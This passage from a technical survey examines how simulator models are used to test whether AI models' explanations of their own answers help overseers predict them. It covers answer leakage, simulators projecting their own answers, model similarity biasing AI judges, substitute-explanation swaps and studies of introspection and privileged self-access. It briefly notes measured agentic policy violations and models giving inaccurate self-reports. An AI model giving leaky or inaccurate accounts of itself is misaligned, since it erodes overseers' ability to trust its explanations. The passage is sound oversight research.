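Pruthi and colleagues prevent leaks by removing the explanations before the test. They compare the simulator to a university applicant who studies an admissions committee's past decisions and the reasons for them, then predicts new decisions without seeing any reasons.

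The main target was a film review classifier. One simulator learned from reviews and the target's answers. Another also received highlights marking the 10% of each review that an explanation method ranked as most important. Both then predicted the target's answers on new reviews without highlights.

To check that leaking answers didn't raise the score, Pruthi and colleagues made highlights that encoded the target's answer by position. The highlights covered the first tenth of the review if the answer was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. Anyone who saw them during the test could predict every answer, but the simulators saw highlights only in training. After training on 1,000 reviews, one simulator scored 82.8% with these highlights, 91.5% with none, and 93.9% with highlights taken from the target's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word.

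The results were less clear for an older type of network, which was trained on 4,000 reviews to predict the highlights along with the answers. It scored 71.1% without highlights, 75.8% with random ones and 77.4% with the cheating ones. With highlights from one of the real methods, it scored only 74.8%, less than with random ones. Extra training material can apparently help even when it explains nothing, so random highlights are a better comparison than no highlights.

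This design also requires a lot of training. Pruthi and colleagues had 30 crowdworkers study 40 reviews each, too few to show any significant difference between methods. The workers who saw random highlights had the highest average score.

Showing explanations only before the test keeps them from leaking individual answers, but they can still give away general information that applies to every case. Poché and colleagues used this design, and the classes-as-concepts control still revealed the hidden names. The design also doesn't stop a simulator from solving the task. Someone who simply learns to judge film reviews will agree with a good film-review classifier most of the time.

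It also measures something slightly different from the usual test, namely whether many explanations together teach a general pattern. Hong and Roth tried both approaches with language models. For explanations that used a fixed template to point out influential parts of the text, the two sets of results correlated weakly or negatively. An explanation that helps a simulator when it is in the prompt may teach it little through training.

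Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, shows highlights during both learning and testing, arguing that this is safe because highlights, unlike written explanations, add no information to the input. But choosing which words to highlight does add information, as the cheating highlights demonstrate. Honest highlights can also leak the answer. In a film review printed by Pruthi and colleagues that mixes complaints with praise, highlighting "this is one to see" makes the verdict clear. Sun found improvements of up to 7.9 points in F1, a measure of predictive accuracy, and some of that could be leakage.

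### Counting information beyond a restated answer

Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, whereas information measures also register changes in the simulator's confidence. The information that an explanation adds is the average over all cases of

log₂ p(answer | case, explanation) − log₂ p(answer | case)

where p is the probability that a trained evaluator model gives to the answer. If the explanation raises this probability from 0.6 to 0.9, it adds about 0.58 bits. An explanation that simply states the answer could raise it to 1 and add 0.74 bits. Without a correction, then, this measure favours leaks over honest explanations.

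*REV* (2022) changes the baseline to a vacuous explanation that restates the answer, and the evaluator credits the real explanation only for what it adds. Repeating the answer should score nothing. *RORA* (2024) argues that people judging an explanation have the question in front of them, not a vacuous explanation. Under REV, an explanation that only restated the question scored a very high 0.436. RORA includes the question in the baseline, which removes credit for task-solving. To deal with leaks, it trains the evaluator not to rely on the parts of an explanation that give the answer away.

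These methods score explanations of a given label, so in a simulation test the evaluator would use the target's answer as the label. Deciding what to discard is difficult because a remark like "I would answer no for any man of his age" can both leak the answer and accurately describe the target's policy. An evaluator trained to disregard that remark would undervalue the explanation.

### Testing the explanation on the target itself

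Sia and colleagues avoid both shortcuts by leaving out the simulator. Their targets judge whether a statement follows from a picture. Suppose one target accepts that "the dog is barking at the girl" and explains that the dog is an animal. A language model uses this explanation to rewrite the statement as "the animal is barking at the girl". If the target doesn't accept the new statement, its behaviour is inconsistent with its explanation.

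On this test, explanations written from the full case scored 0.126 and those written from the label alone scored −0.245, the reverse of the LAS ranking. But the method depends on accurate rewriting and on explanations with clear logical consequences. It also can't show whether an overseer would have drawn the right conclusion from the explanation, which is the reason for using a simulator.

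## Measuring how far the simulator predicts its own answers

An evaluator who keeps the simulator has to account for the simulator's own answers. A simulator asked to predict what the target will say about the second heart patient may just diagnose him itself and give that diagnosis as its prediction. Psychologists call this projection.

Detecting projection requires another condition, in which the simulator answers every case itself and the prompt doesn't mention a target. Each case then has the target's answer, the simulator's own answer and the simulator's prediction of the target's answer. Actual similarity is the share of cases where the simulator's own answer matches the target's. Assumed similarity is the share of cases where the simulator's prediction matches its own answer.

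Comparing predictions with the correct labels, as Poché and colleagues did for the film reviews, can also reveal projection. But this check fails when the simulator's own answers are often wrong, or when there is no correct answer, as in the car dilemmas. Recording the simulator's own answers works in both cases.

The simulator should give its own answer in a separate conversation, since an answer it has just given could influence its prediction. It should see the question in the same words as the target did. Because models answer partly at random, it should answer each case several times.

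An explanation can also change the simulator's own answer. Suppose it persuades the simulator that borderline cholesterol hardly matters, and this changes the simulator's diagnosis of the second patient. The simulator may then predict that the target will give the new diagnosis. The evaluator can check for this by showing the simulator the same reasoning as anonymous notes and asking for its own answer again. If its predictions and its own answers change on the same cases, the simulator may have learned more about cardiology than about the target.

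### Two explanations with the same gain

Suppose an evaluator tests two explanations on 200 yes/no cases, using a different simulator for each explanation. Each simulator's own answers match the target's on 150 cases and differ on the other 50.

| Condition | Correct where own answer matches target's (150) | Correct where they differ (50) | Simulation accuracy | Assumed similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
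| Before explanation A | 140 | 10 | 75% | 90% |
| After explanation A | 140 | 30 | 85% | 80% |
| Before explanation B | 125 | 25 | 75% | 75% |
| After explanation B | 145 | 25 | 85% | 85% |

Both explanations have a simulation gain of 10 points and an NSG of 40%. On the 50 cases where the two models' answers differ, the simulator can be right only by predicting an answer other than its own. It was right on 10 of these cases without an explanation and on 30 with explanation A. Explanation B produced no gain on them, and its whole gain came from cases where the two models gave the same answer but the simulator, without the explanation, had predicted a different one.

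So only explanation A helped a simulator find more of the cases where the target's answer differs from its own. Explanation B had some value, though. Before reading it, the simulator predicted an answer different from its own on 50 cases and was right on 25. Afterwards it did so on 30 cases and was still right on 25. If the explanation had merely encouraged projection, the simulator would have lost some of those 25 correct predictions. Still, a few paragraphs of textbook cardiology might have produced the same gain, by making the simulator surer of diagnoses that most models would make.

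Actual similarity is also a useful benchmark. A simulator that always predicted its own answer would have scored 75% here, and neither simulator beat that score before reading an explanation. The evaluator needs enough cases of disagreement to estimate the success rate on them precisely. With 50 cases, a success rate near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Weighing the target's answer against the simulator's own

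Counting works for yes/no answers. For probabilities or ratings, a regression does the same job, and West and Kenny proposed a suitable one in 2011, the truth and bias model. They designed it for people judging other people, so using it on a simulator and a target is an adaptation:

prediction = b + t × (target's answer) + o × (own answer) + error

The weight t measures how closely the predictions follow the target's answers when the simulator's own answers stay fixed, and o measures how closely they follow the simulator's own answers when the target's stay fixed. If the evaluator first subtracts the target's average answer from both the predictions and the target's answers, and the simulator's average answer from its own answers, b shows whether the simulator predicts heart disease too often overall. The evaluator could also add the target's earlier answer as a predictor, to detect any tendency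 to predict changes.

When all three variables are standardised, meaning rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weights depend only on three correlations:

t = (r_PT − r_PO × r_TO) / (1 − r_TO²)

o = (r_PO − r_PT × r_TO) / (1 − r_TO²)

Here P is the prediction, T the target's answer and O the own answer. Suppose the target's answers and the own answers correlate at 0.6, and an explanation has these effects:

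| | r_PT | r_PO | t | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| With explanation | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

The predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the target's answers, exactly what a simulator would reach by only projecting its own answers onto the target. Once the regression had accounted for projection, the target's answers had a weight of only 0.09. With the explanation, the target's answers influenced the predictions more than the simulator's own answers did.

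A perfect simulator would have a weight of 1 on the target's answers and 0 on its own. Its predictions would still correlate at 0.6 with its own answers, because the target's answers do. Assumed similarity should therefore fall towards actual similarity as predictions improve, and an evaluator who expected it to reach zero would be expecting the simulator to make errors.

The same formulas apply to the 200 invented cases. If yes and no are equally common throughout, each correlation is twice the rate of agreement, minus one. Explanation A then raises t from 0.13 to 0.53 and lowers o from 0.73 to 0.33. Explanation B raises both weights from 0.33 to 0.47. This fits the counts, in which B's simulator projected more but was also better at choosing when not to.

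Noisy measurements of a simulator's own answers can make it look better informed about the target than it is. Suppose a simulator purely projects, and two sets of measurements of its own answers correlate at only 0.8. If the underlying similarity between its answers and the target's is still 0.6, the regression would give the target's answers a weight of about 0.17, although their true weight is zero. Averaging several of the simulator's own answers for each case reduces the problem.

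### What other models would have answered

A high weight on the target's answers doesn't prove that the simulator has information about this particular target, because the simulator's own answers may be unusual. If it diagnoses heart disease more readily than most models and has information about that difference, it can predict the usual answer instead of its own. Even explanation A's gain could have come about this way, if the explanation had led the simulator to use information it already had about how models normally answer.

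Cronbach's work on how people judge each other deals with this problem. Cronbach considered a judge who predicts several people's answers to several questions, and split each error into four parts. With targets in place of people and patients in place of questions, the parts are these:

| Component | What a simulator must know to do well on it |
|---|---|
| Elevation | How often the targets diagnose heart disease overall |
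| Differential elevation | Which targets diagnose it more often than others |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which patients the targets tend to diagnose with it |
| Differential accuracy | Which target departs from that pattern, and on which patients |

The components come from averaging in different directions. Write y for a prediction and x for the actual answer, with o standing for the target and i for the patient. A bar means an average, over everything left out of the subscript. Then

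y_oi − x_oi = (ȳ − x̄) + [(ȳ_o − ȳ) − (x̄_o − x̄)] + [(ȳ_i − ȳ) − (x̄_i − x̄)] + remainder

and the remainder is the error in differential accuracy. Averaged over all targets and patients, the squares of the four parts add up exactly to the average squared error.

A judge can do well on stereotype accuracy without any insight into individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* gives the example of a judge who knows that a person went to Harvard and believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident. If the prejudice happens to be true, the judge will score well on an empathy test.

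Cronbach tried the method on eight job candidates who had interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers to eight questions about the interviews. Their predictions of the average answer to each question correlated with the actual averages at about 0.74, while the correlations for differences between individuals were generally low. Judges were consistent from question to question in how much they assumed people differed (a reliability of 0.79), but not in how well they could tell who differed (0.18). As Cronbach says, a sample of eight people can only illustrate the method. Even so, a judge's stable score may reflect a habit rather than skill.

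Later researchers turned the distinction into a regression called the social accuracy model. *Who Did I Swipe On?* (2025) applies it to online dating. The researchers subtract the average self-description from each person's own, trait by trait, which leaves a profile of what is distinctive about that person. They then predict other people's impressions of the person from the average and distinctive profiles together. The weight on the average profile measures normative accuracy, and the weight on the distinctive profile measures distinctive accuracy.

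Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022) explain in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* why distinctive accuracy is better evidence of knowing someone than normative accuracy. A perceiver can achieve normative accuracy just by knowing that people are typically more outgoing than careless. Distinctive accuracy requires seeing, for example, that one man is more shy than reliable compared with most people, which is hard to do by luck. People generally show less distinctive accuracy than normative accuracy.

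The statistical model can be applied to simulation tests if several other models answer the same cases. The evaluator averages their answers to each case and subtracts that average from the target's answer. The evaluator then regresses the simulator's predictions on the average, the difference, and the simulator's own answer. If an explanation raises only the weight on the average, the simulator has learned about models in general. Mayne and colleagues had 18 targets, which would be enough for a rough average, though the result would depend on which models were included.

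The two kinds of accuracy can move in opposite directions. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* describes a theory that people who try hard to be accurate should see more of what is distinctive about a person and less of what is typical. Something similar might explain Poché and colleagues' finding that explicit instructions to simulate the target generally lowered agreement with it. Their overall score can't show whether the simulators got better at predicting the target's peculiarities but worse at predicting everything else.

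### When projection is the best available strategy

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reports four studies in which people overestimated how common their own responses were. Participants also thought that responses unlike their own revealed more about the person who gave them.

A person's own answer is evidence, often good evidence, of how others will answer. Most people are in the majority on most questions, so someone who knows nothing else does well to guess that others agree with them. Suppose a simulator's own answers match the target's 75% of the time. Without further information, predicting a different answer has a one in four chance of being right, so the simulator should predict its own answer in every case. Its assumed similarity would then be 100% against an actual similarity of 75%, but this would not be a mistake, because the simulator could not know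 which quarter of its predictions to change.

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, compared how much weight people gave their own attitudes when predicting other people's with how much they should have given them. Each subject predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow graduate student or their own spouse. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Among those predicting consumers, 63% relied on their own attitudes too much, compared with 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. Even people who assumed too much agreement could often have gained by relying more on their own attitudes, because they had trouble finding other information about the target and using it consistently.

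Cronbach's algebra helps explain why. Suppose a judge's predictions of how individuals differ correlate at 0.4 with the real differences and have the same spread. If the true variance is 1, the average squared error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. A judge who predicted the same average for everyone would have an error of 1.0. The first judge has real information but predicts larger differences than it supports. The best spread is 0.4 times the true one, which reduces the error to 0.84. A simulator that departs from its own answers because of a vague explanation can lose accuracy in the same way.

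It is therefore rational for a simulator to project its own answers onto the model it is predicting. But predictions made this way give an evaluator no reason to credit the explanation, since the simulator would make the same predictions without it. Projection also doesn't help an overseer with behaviour that differs widely between models, such as the agentic policy violations that Blandfort and Pawar measured.

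### How alike two models are

Actual similarity may be high for a dull reason. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If the two models match on 91% of questions instead of 82%, k is 0.5.

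With more than two options, error consistency has a flaw, because it counts two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong answers. It also ignores confidence. A model that splits its probability 49 to 51 between two options and one that splits it 51 to 49 give opposite answers, although they hardly differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure that fixes both problems, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA. It keeps the formula for k but redefines the two quantities in it:

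c_obs = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p₁ × p₂

c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give an option, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give the correct option, and n is the number of options. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are both 0.7 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. Observed agreement of 0.64 would give a CAPA of 0.25.

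A low CAPA doesn't always mean that two models differ. Two identical copies of a model that splits its probability evenly on every yes/no question would score zero. Computing CAPA also requires the correct answers, which the own-answer condition does not. How well projection works depends on plain agreement, whatever its source. The evaluator should therefore use actual similarity to measure projection, and CAPA to check whether the agreement goes beyond both models being right.

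Similarity is also linked to how models judge other models' answers. The CAPA researchers had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). For all nine judges, greater similarity still predicted higher marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. They note that this doesn't establish causation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

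Their finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes may matter most for simulation tests. They sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers, so shared ownership can't explain the finding. If the trend holds for newer models, projection will succeed more often and cases of disagreement will become harder to find.

### A model is most like itself

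Similarity can also be mistaken for self-knowledge. A model that predicts its own behaviour better than another model's may have special information about itself, or it may simply be using its own answers as its predictions, which works best for the model it resembles most.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, separated these possibilities with 21 open-weight models. They used pairs of sentences with a small difference that made one ungrammatical. For each pair, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences, and then from its answers to questions such as which was the better English sentence. If a model has inside information, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model.

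The models chose the grammatical sentence well above chance with both methods, so they could handle the questions. Yet the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model trained from a different random starting point. After a regression controlled for similarity, models' stated preferences matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in ordinary text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result.

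That regression fits a straight line, and a model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1, the end of the scale. If the true relationship curves there, the line will give the wrong expected result for a model paired with itself. The comparison with near-twins is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the line. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found limited and unreliable signs of self-knowledge in Claude models by planting concepts in their internal activity.

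The same control is useful when an evaluator compares simulators. A simulator from the target's own family may score highest with the target's explanations. Before concluding that it understands them best, the evaluator should check whether it still scores highest among simulators whose own answers match the target's equally often.

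## Substituting an explanation written by another model

Some of the gain from an explanation may not be specific to the target. To estimate how much, the evaluator can replace the explanation with one that another model wrote for the same answer (a substitute explanation) and measure the gain again.

In the heart-disease example, the target said the first patient had no heart disease. The evaluator asks several other models about the same patient, keeps the ones that also answered no, and collects their explanations. The simulator then predicts the target's answer about the second patient with no explanation, with the target's explanation, and with a substitute from one of these models. The rest of the prompt stays the same. The substitute has to defend the same answer as the target, because an argument that the first patient does have heart disease would mislead the simulator whoever wrote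 it.

If both kinds of explanation share one no-explanation baseline, the advantage of the target's own explanation is

NSG_own − NSG_sub = (A_own − A_sub) / (1 − A_without)

where A_own and A_sub are simulation accuracy with the target's own explanations and with substitutes.

### How much of the gain survives the swap

Mayne and colleagues took every substitute explanation from outside the target's model family, so that no closely related model wrote it. They used at most the three best models from each family to keep the quality of the substitutes high. The last column below shows the gain with substitutes divided by the gain with the target's own explanations.

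| Target family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with substitutes | Advantage in points (95% interval) | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 92% |

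Substitute explanations therefore reproduced 88% to 95% of the normalised gain. The target's own explanations had a small but statistically clear advantage in every family. Simulators without explanations were wrong about 29% of the time, so the advantage is roughly half an extra correct prediction per hundred for Gemma 3 and a little over one for GPT-5.

The share of the gain that substitutes reproduce depends on which models write them. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exchanged explanations only with each other, substitutes reproduced between 72% and 90% of the gain, depending on the target and how much reasoning the models did. The advantage of a model's own explanations over substitutes also varied by task. It was 4.6 points on breast cancer recurrence and 4.0 on heart disease, but only 0.9 on the car dilemmas, where explanations of any kind helped little.

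### Shared reasons make the difference too small

Another model's explanation can also be informative about the target, so it would be a mistake to conclude that nine tenths of what the explanations convey is generic. Suppose the target and an outside model both treat high blood pressure as decisive, and both explanations state this. The outside model's explanation then accurately describes the target's policy, even though that model had no information about the target. A simulator that reads it learns something true about the target, and the swap counts all of that as reproducible by anyone.

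Requiring matching answers may also understate the value of the target's own explanations, because Mayne and colleagues had to drop any question on which no outside model gave the target's answer. The target is most unusual on those questions, and its own explanation might have added the most there.

An evaluator can test whether a substitute explanation helps the simulator because it describes reasons the two models share or because it argues for the target's original answer. If shared reasons explain the benefit, substitutes from models that usually answer like the target should help more than those from models that don't. They should also help when the target changes its answer, whereas an argument for the original answer would not.

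### Other sources of the target's advantage

The difference can also overstate what the target knows about itself if the target simply writes clearer explanations than the models that supply the substitutes. But each family's explanations also served as substitutes for the other families'. If writing quality were all that mattered, the families that write less clearly would have scored lower with their own explanations than with the substitutes, and no family did.

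The style of an explanation could still reveal which model is the target. A simulator might attribute clumsy prose to a small model and predict cruder diagnoses. To control for this, the evaluator could have another model rewrite all the explanations in one style without changing the reasons, then repeat the swap.

The target may also have information that the outsider lacks, because many of the targets produced a private reasoning trace that they could draw on when explaining themselves. Mayne and colleagues give two reasons to think that these traces don't account for the whole advantage. The Gemma 3 models don't produce them, yet their own explanations still did slightly better than substitutes. GPT-5.2's advantage was largest with reasoning switched off, at 8.9 points, though the interval ran from 4.5 to 13.2.

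Mayne and colleagues conclude that the target's explanations contain information that nobody could derive from its inputs and outputs, but their experiment doesn't show this, because the outside models had not studied those inputs and outputs. Each one explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's. An outside model that had studied fifty of the target's diagnoses might have detected how heavily the target weighs blood pressure and written an equally useful explanation.

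The swap shows that the target's explanations contain a little information specific to the target, which is useful to an overseer. It doesn't show that the target has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

### Which simulators read which explanations

A fair comparison gives both kinds of explanation to the same simulators. Mayne and colleagues say in their main text that they excluded simulators from both the target's family and the family of the model that wrote the substitutes. This was sensible, since Gemma 3 27B appeared to favour explanations from other Gemma models. Their equations, however, exclude only the target's family for the target's own explanations and only the substitute writer's family for the substitutes. Under these equations, Qwen3-32B would read the substitutes for a Qwen target but not the target's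 own explanations.

That could matter, because Qwen3-32B was the least accurate of the five simulators. With explanations, the other four average 81.2% accuracy, while the mix of simulators reading the substitutes would average about 80.2%. If both conditions share one baseline, this one-point gap corresponds to about 3.6 points of NSG, which is more than Qwen's reported advantage.

For Gemini targets, the bias would instead count against their own explanations by more than four points, since the most accurate simulator, Gemini 3 Flash, would not receive them. Their own explanations still did better. None of the five simulators was a Claude model, so all five would receive Claude's own explanations, and the bias would be close to zero.

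These estimates are rough because they use each simulator's average over all the targets. They suggest that the biases nearly cancel across the five families, leaving an average advantage of about 2.8 points. So the advantage is probably real even if the equations are right, but the comparison between families is much less reliable. For each target, anyone repeating the experiment should use the same set of simulators for the baseline, the target's explanations and the substitutes.

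### Outsiders' guesses about people's reasons

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made a similar comparison with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people usually explain their own behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, based on general theories about what influences behaviour, rather than by observing their thinking. These explanations are right if the plausible cause happens to be the real one, and wrong if the real cause was something people didn't notice or wouldn't have suspected.

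The evidence they review includes an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which people wrote essays opposing their own views. Their opinions moved towards what they had written. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions, apparently unaware of the change.

If people rely on general theories, an outsider who knows the same facts should guess their reasons about as well as they can report them. Nisbett and Bellows (1977) tested this with students who judged a job applicant from a file and then reported how much each detail had influenced them. Outsiders who hadn't seen the file guessed how such details would affect a judgment. Their guesses closely resembled the students' reports, and for most kinds of judgment neither matched the measured influence. Wilson and Nisbett later described four experiments in which people reported no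 influence from things that had substantially affected them, and substantial influence from things that had hardly affected them.

Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and had defined causes so that people couldn't have access to them. In the job-applicant study, for example, the experimenters measured a detail's influence by comparing students who had read different versions of the file. The students couldn't make that comparison themselves because each had read only one version. Smith and Miller also objected to the statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that the students did have access to their reasons. They recommended asking when people have such access instead of whether they have it.

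Another reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that similarity between people's reports and outsiders' guesses is ambiguous evidence. The two might match because both are guesses, or because people know their reasons and outsiders guess them correctly.

This comparison has the same ambiguity as the swap. Another model's explanation can work as well as the target's own even when the target knows its reasons perfectly, if those reasons are ordinary enough to guess. The comparison is more informative when the target decides in a way that outsiders wouldn't expect.

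### Reports about internal states

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compared models with outsiders by asking about a model's internal state instead of its reasons. The state was sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. Other models that saw only the request and the sentence judged the temperature just as well, and neither group did better than chance.

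Sampling temperature is a hard test because it takes effect only after the network has calculated how likely each word is, so the network may contain no trace of it to report. But the comparison illustrates why a correct report isn't enough. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly say that he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore count a report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

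Even a method that reads a model's internal activity directly may reveal nothing beyond the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined methods in which a language model receives the target model's internal activity and answers questions about it. The questions were about facts such as the currency of a country that the target had just read about. As a control, the researchers gave the same language model the input text instead of the internal activity.

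With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two methods answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, and so did the control. With Ministral 8B, the method scored 61% and the control 68%. The method beat the control on some kinds of question, including which sports athletes play, so the activity is sometimes useful. But in another experiment, when the language model had knowledge that the target lacked, it tended to supply that knowledge as if it had read it from the target. A simulator that projects its own answers makes much the same mistake.

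*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show models observing their internal states. In one, experimenters sort sentences into two classes according to the model's internal activity, and the model learns from examples to predict the class. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models. When they made the classes arbitrary, so that a sentence's meaning no longer revealed its class, the models did little better than always choosing the more common class.

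The other kind was Lindsey's method of planting a concept in a model's internal activity and asking whether it notices. Singh and colleagues added trials that steered the model towards the concept through the prompt alone. Four open-weight models often reported this prompting as interference with their internal activity, even though they were instructed to distinguish the two. They may have detected that something was unusual but not where it came from. The researchers couldn't run this check on the Claude model that Lindsey tested.

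They also describe a more positive result that comes closer to what is needed from explanations. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, an outsider couldn't have guessed them from a theory of what usually matters. Still, the models may have recalled something that training had taught them about themselves, rather than observing their decisions as they made them. That difference might not matter to an overseer who only wants better predictions.

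### Training an outsider on the target's behaviour

Other models predict a target model better if they can study its behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 30,000 examples to answer questions about its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same number of examples about the first. The questions were about simple properties of the answer the first model would give, such as its second letter, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option. If the examples were the only source of information, both models should have learned to predict the first model's behaviour equally well.

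Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. When the target was GPT-4o, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the result. More training examples didn't close the gap either, since in a separate test GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

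The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it to predict anything. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour would have kept predicting that behaviour.

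Later papers cite *Looking Inward* both for and against privileged access, and it reports results of both kinds. Llama and the trained GPT-4o each predicted whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. This result, which counts against privileged access, is the more relevant one for simulation tests because it concerns how a change in the prompt affects an answer.

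Binder and colleagues suggest that a model succeeds on the simple properties by simulating itself. When asked for the second letter of its answer, it may work out the answer internally and then report its second letter. That would also explain why models couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since such properties are hard to work out before writing anything.

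Self-simulation is a form of projection in which the model is its own target. A model that can predict its own answer may still be unable to identify the reason for it. For example, it could predict its diagnosis of the second patient perfectly and still give the wrong reason for that diagnosis.

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen and colleagues brought the test closer to explanations by having models predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a specific behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. A model that knew why it made the mistake should be able to predict this change.

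To test for privileged access, the researchers used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B as targets. They trained both models on 23,944 claims about each target and tested them on well over a thousand new ones. For each target, the other model did as well as the target itself. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training and seeing only the transcript and the claim, did at least about as well as any of the trained models.

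This negative result is more relevant than the one on temperature, but it may not be final. A different group, led by Belinda Li, had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting the effect of hints planted in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues aren't certain why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or models may benefit from any inside information only after they learn how the target generally behaves, which takes more examples when the behaviours are varied. Both targets were also small, so the result provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

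### A better-informed substitute

An evaluator could make the swap more demanding by letting the outside model study the target before writing the substitute. The outside model would read, say, fifty of the target's diagnoses, none from the test, and then explain why the target thinks the first patient is healthy. The simulator would still see only the explanation. Unlike in the original swap, the outside model would be trying to describe the target, and it would not have to give the same diagnosis itself.

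If simulators did as well with the informed substitute as with the target's own explanation, there would be no reason to think the target has privileged access. Its explanation might still be useful, because the overseer wouldn't have to collect fifty answers. If simulators did better with the target's explanation, even after controlling for style and the reasoning trace, that would be much stronger evidence of privileged access than the original swap can provide.

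The number of answers matters when interpreting either result. An outsider that needs ten thousand answers to match one paragraph from the target is a poor replacement for it in practice. The evaluator could repeat the test with ten, fifty and several hundred answers, and report how many the outsider needs for its explanations to be as useful as the target's.

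## Fitting the lens model to a target model and its simulator

Swapping explanations shows how much of the gain depends on the target's own words, but not why the simulator mispredicts the target. Suppose a simulator predicts a target's heart-disease diagnoses poorly. It may base its predictions on cholesterol when the target relies on blood pressure. It may use the right factors but apply them inconsistently. Or the target's answers may depend on something the simulator leaves out. Psychologists who study human judgment use two regressions to tell these faults apart.

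### Brunswik's lens

Egon Brunswik, a perception psychologist, studied how people judge things they can't observe directly. To judge how far away a tree is, people use cues such as the size of its image on the retina and how clear it looks, none of which is fully reliable. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, compare the cues to a lens through which a person views the object. The usual diagram has the truth on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in between. A line from the truth to each cue shows how well that cue indicates the truth, and a line from each cue to the judgment shows how strongly the judge relies on it.

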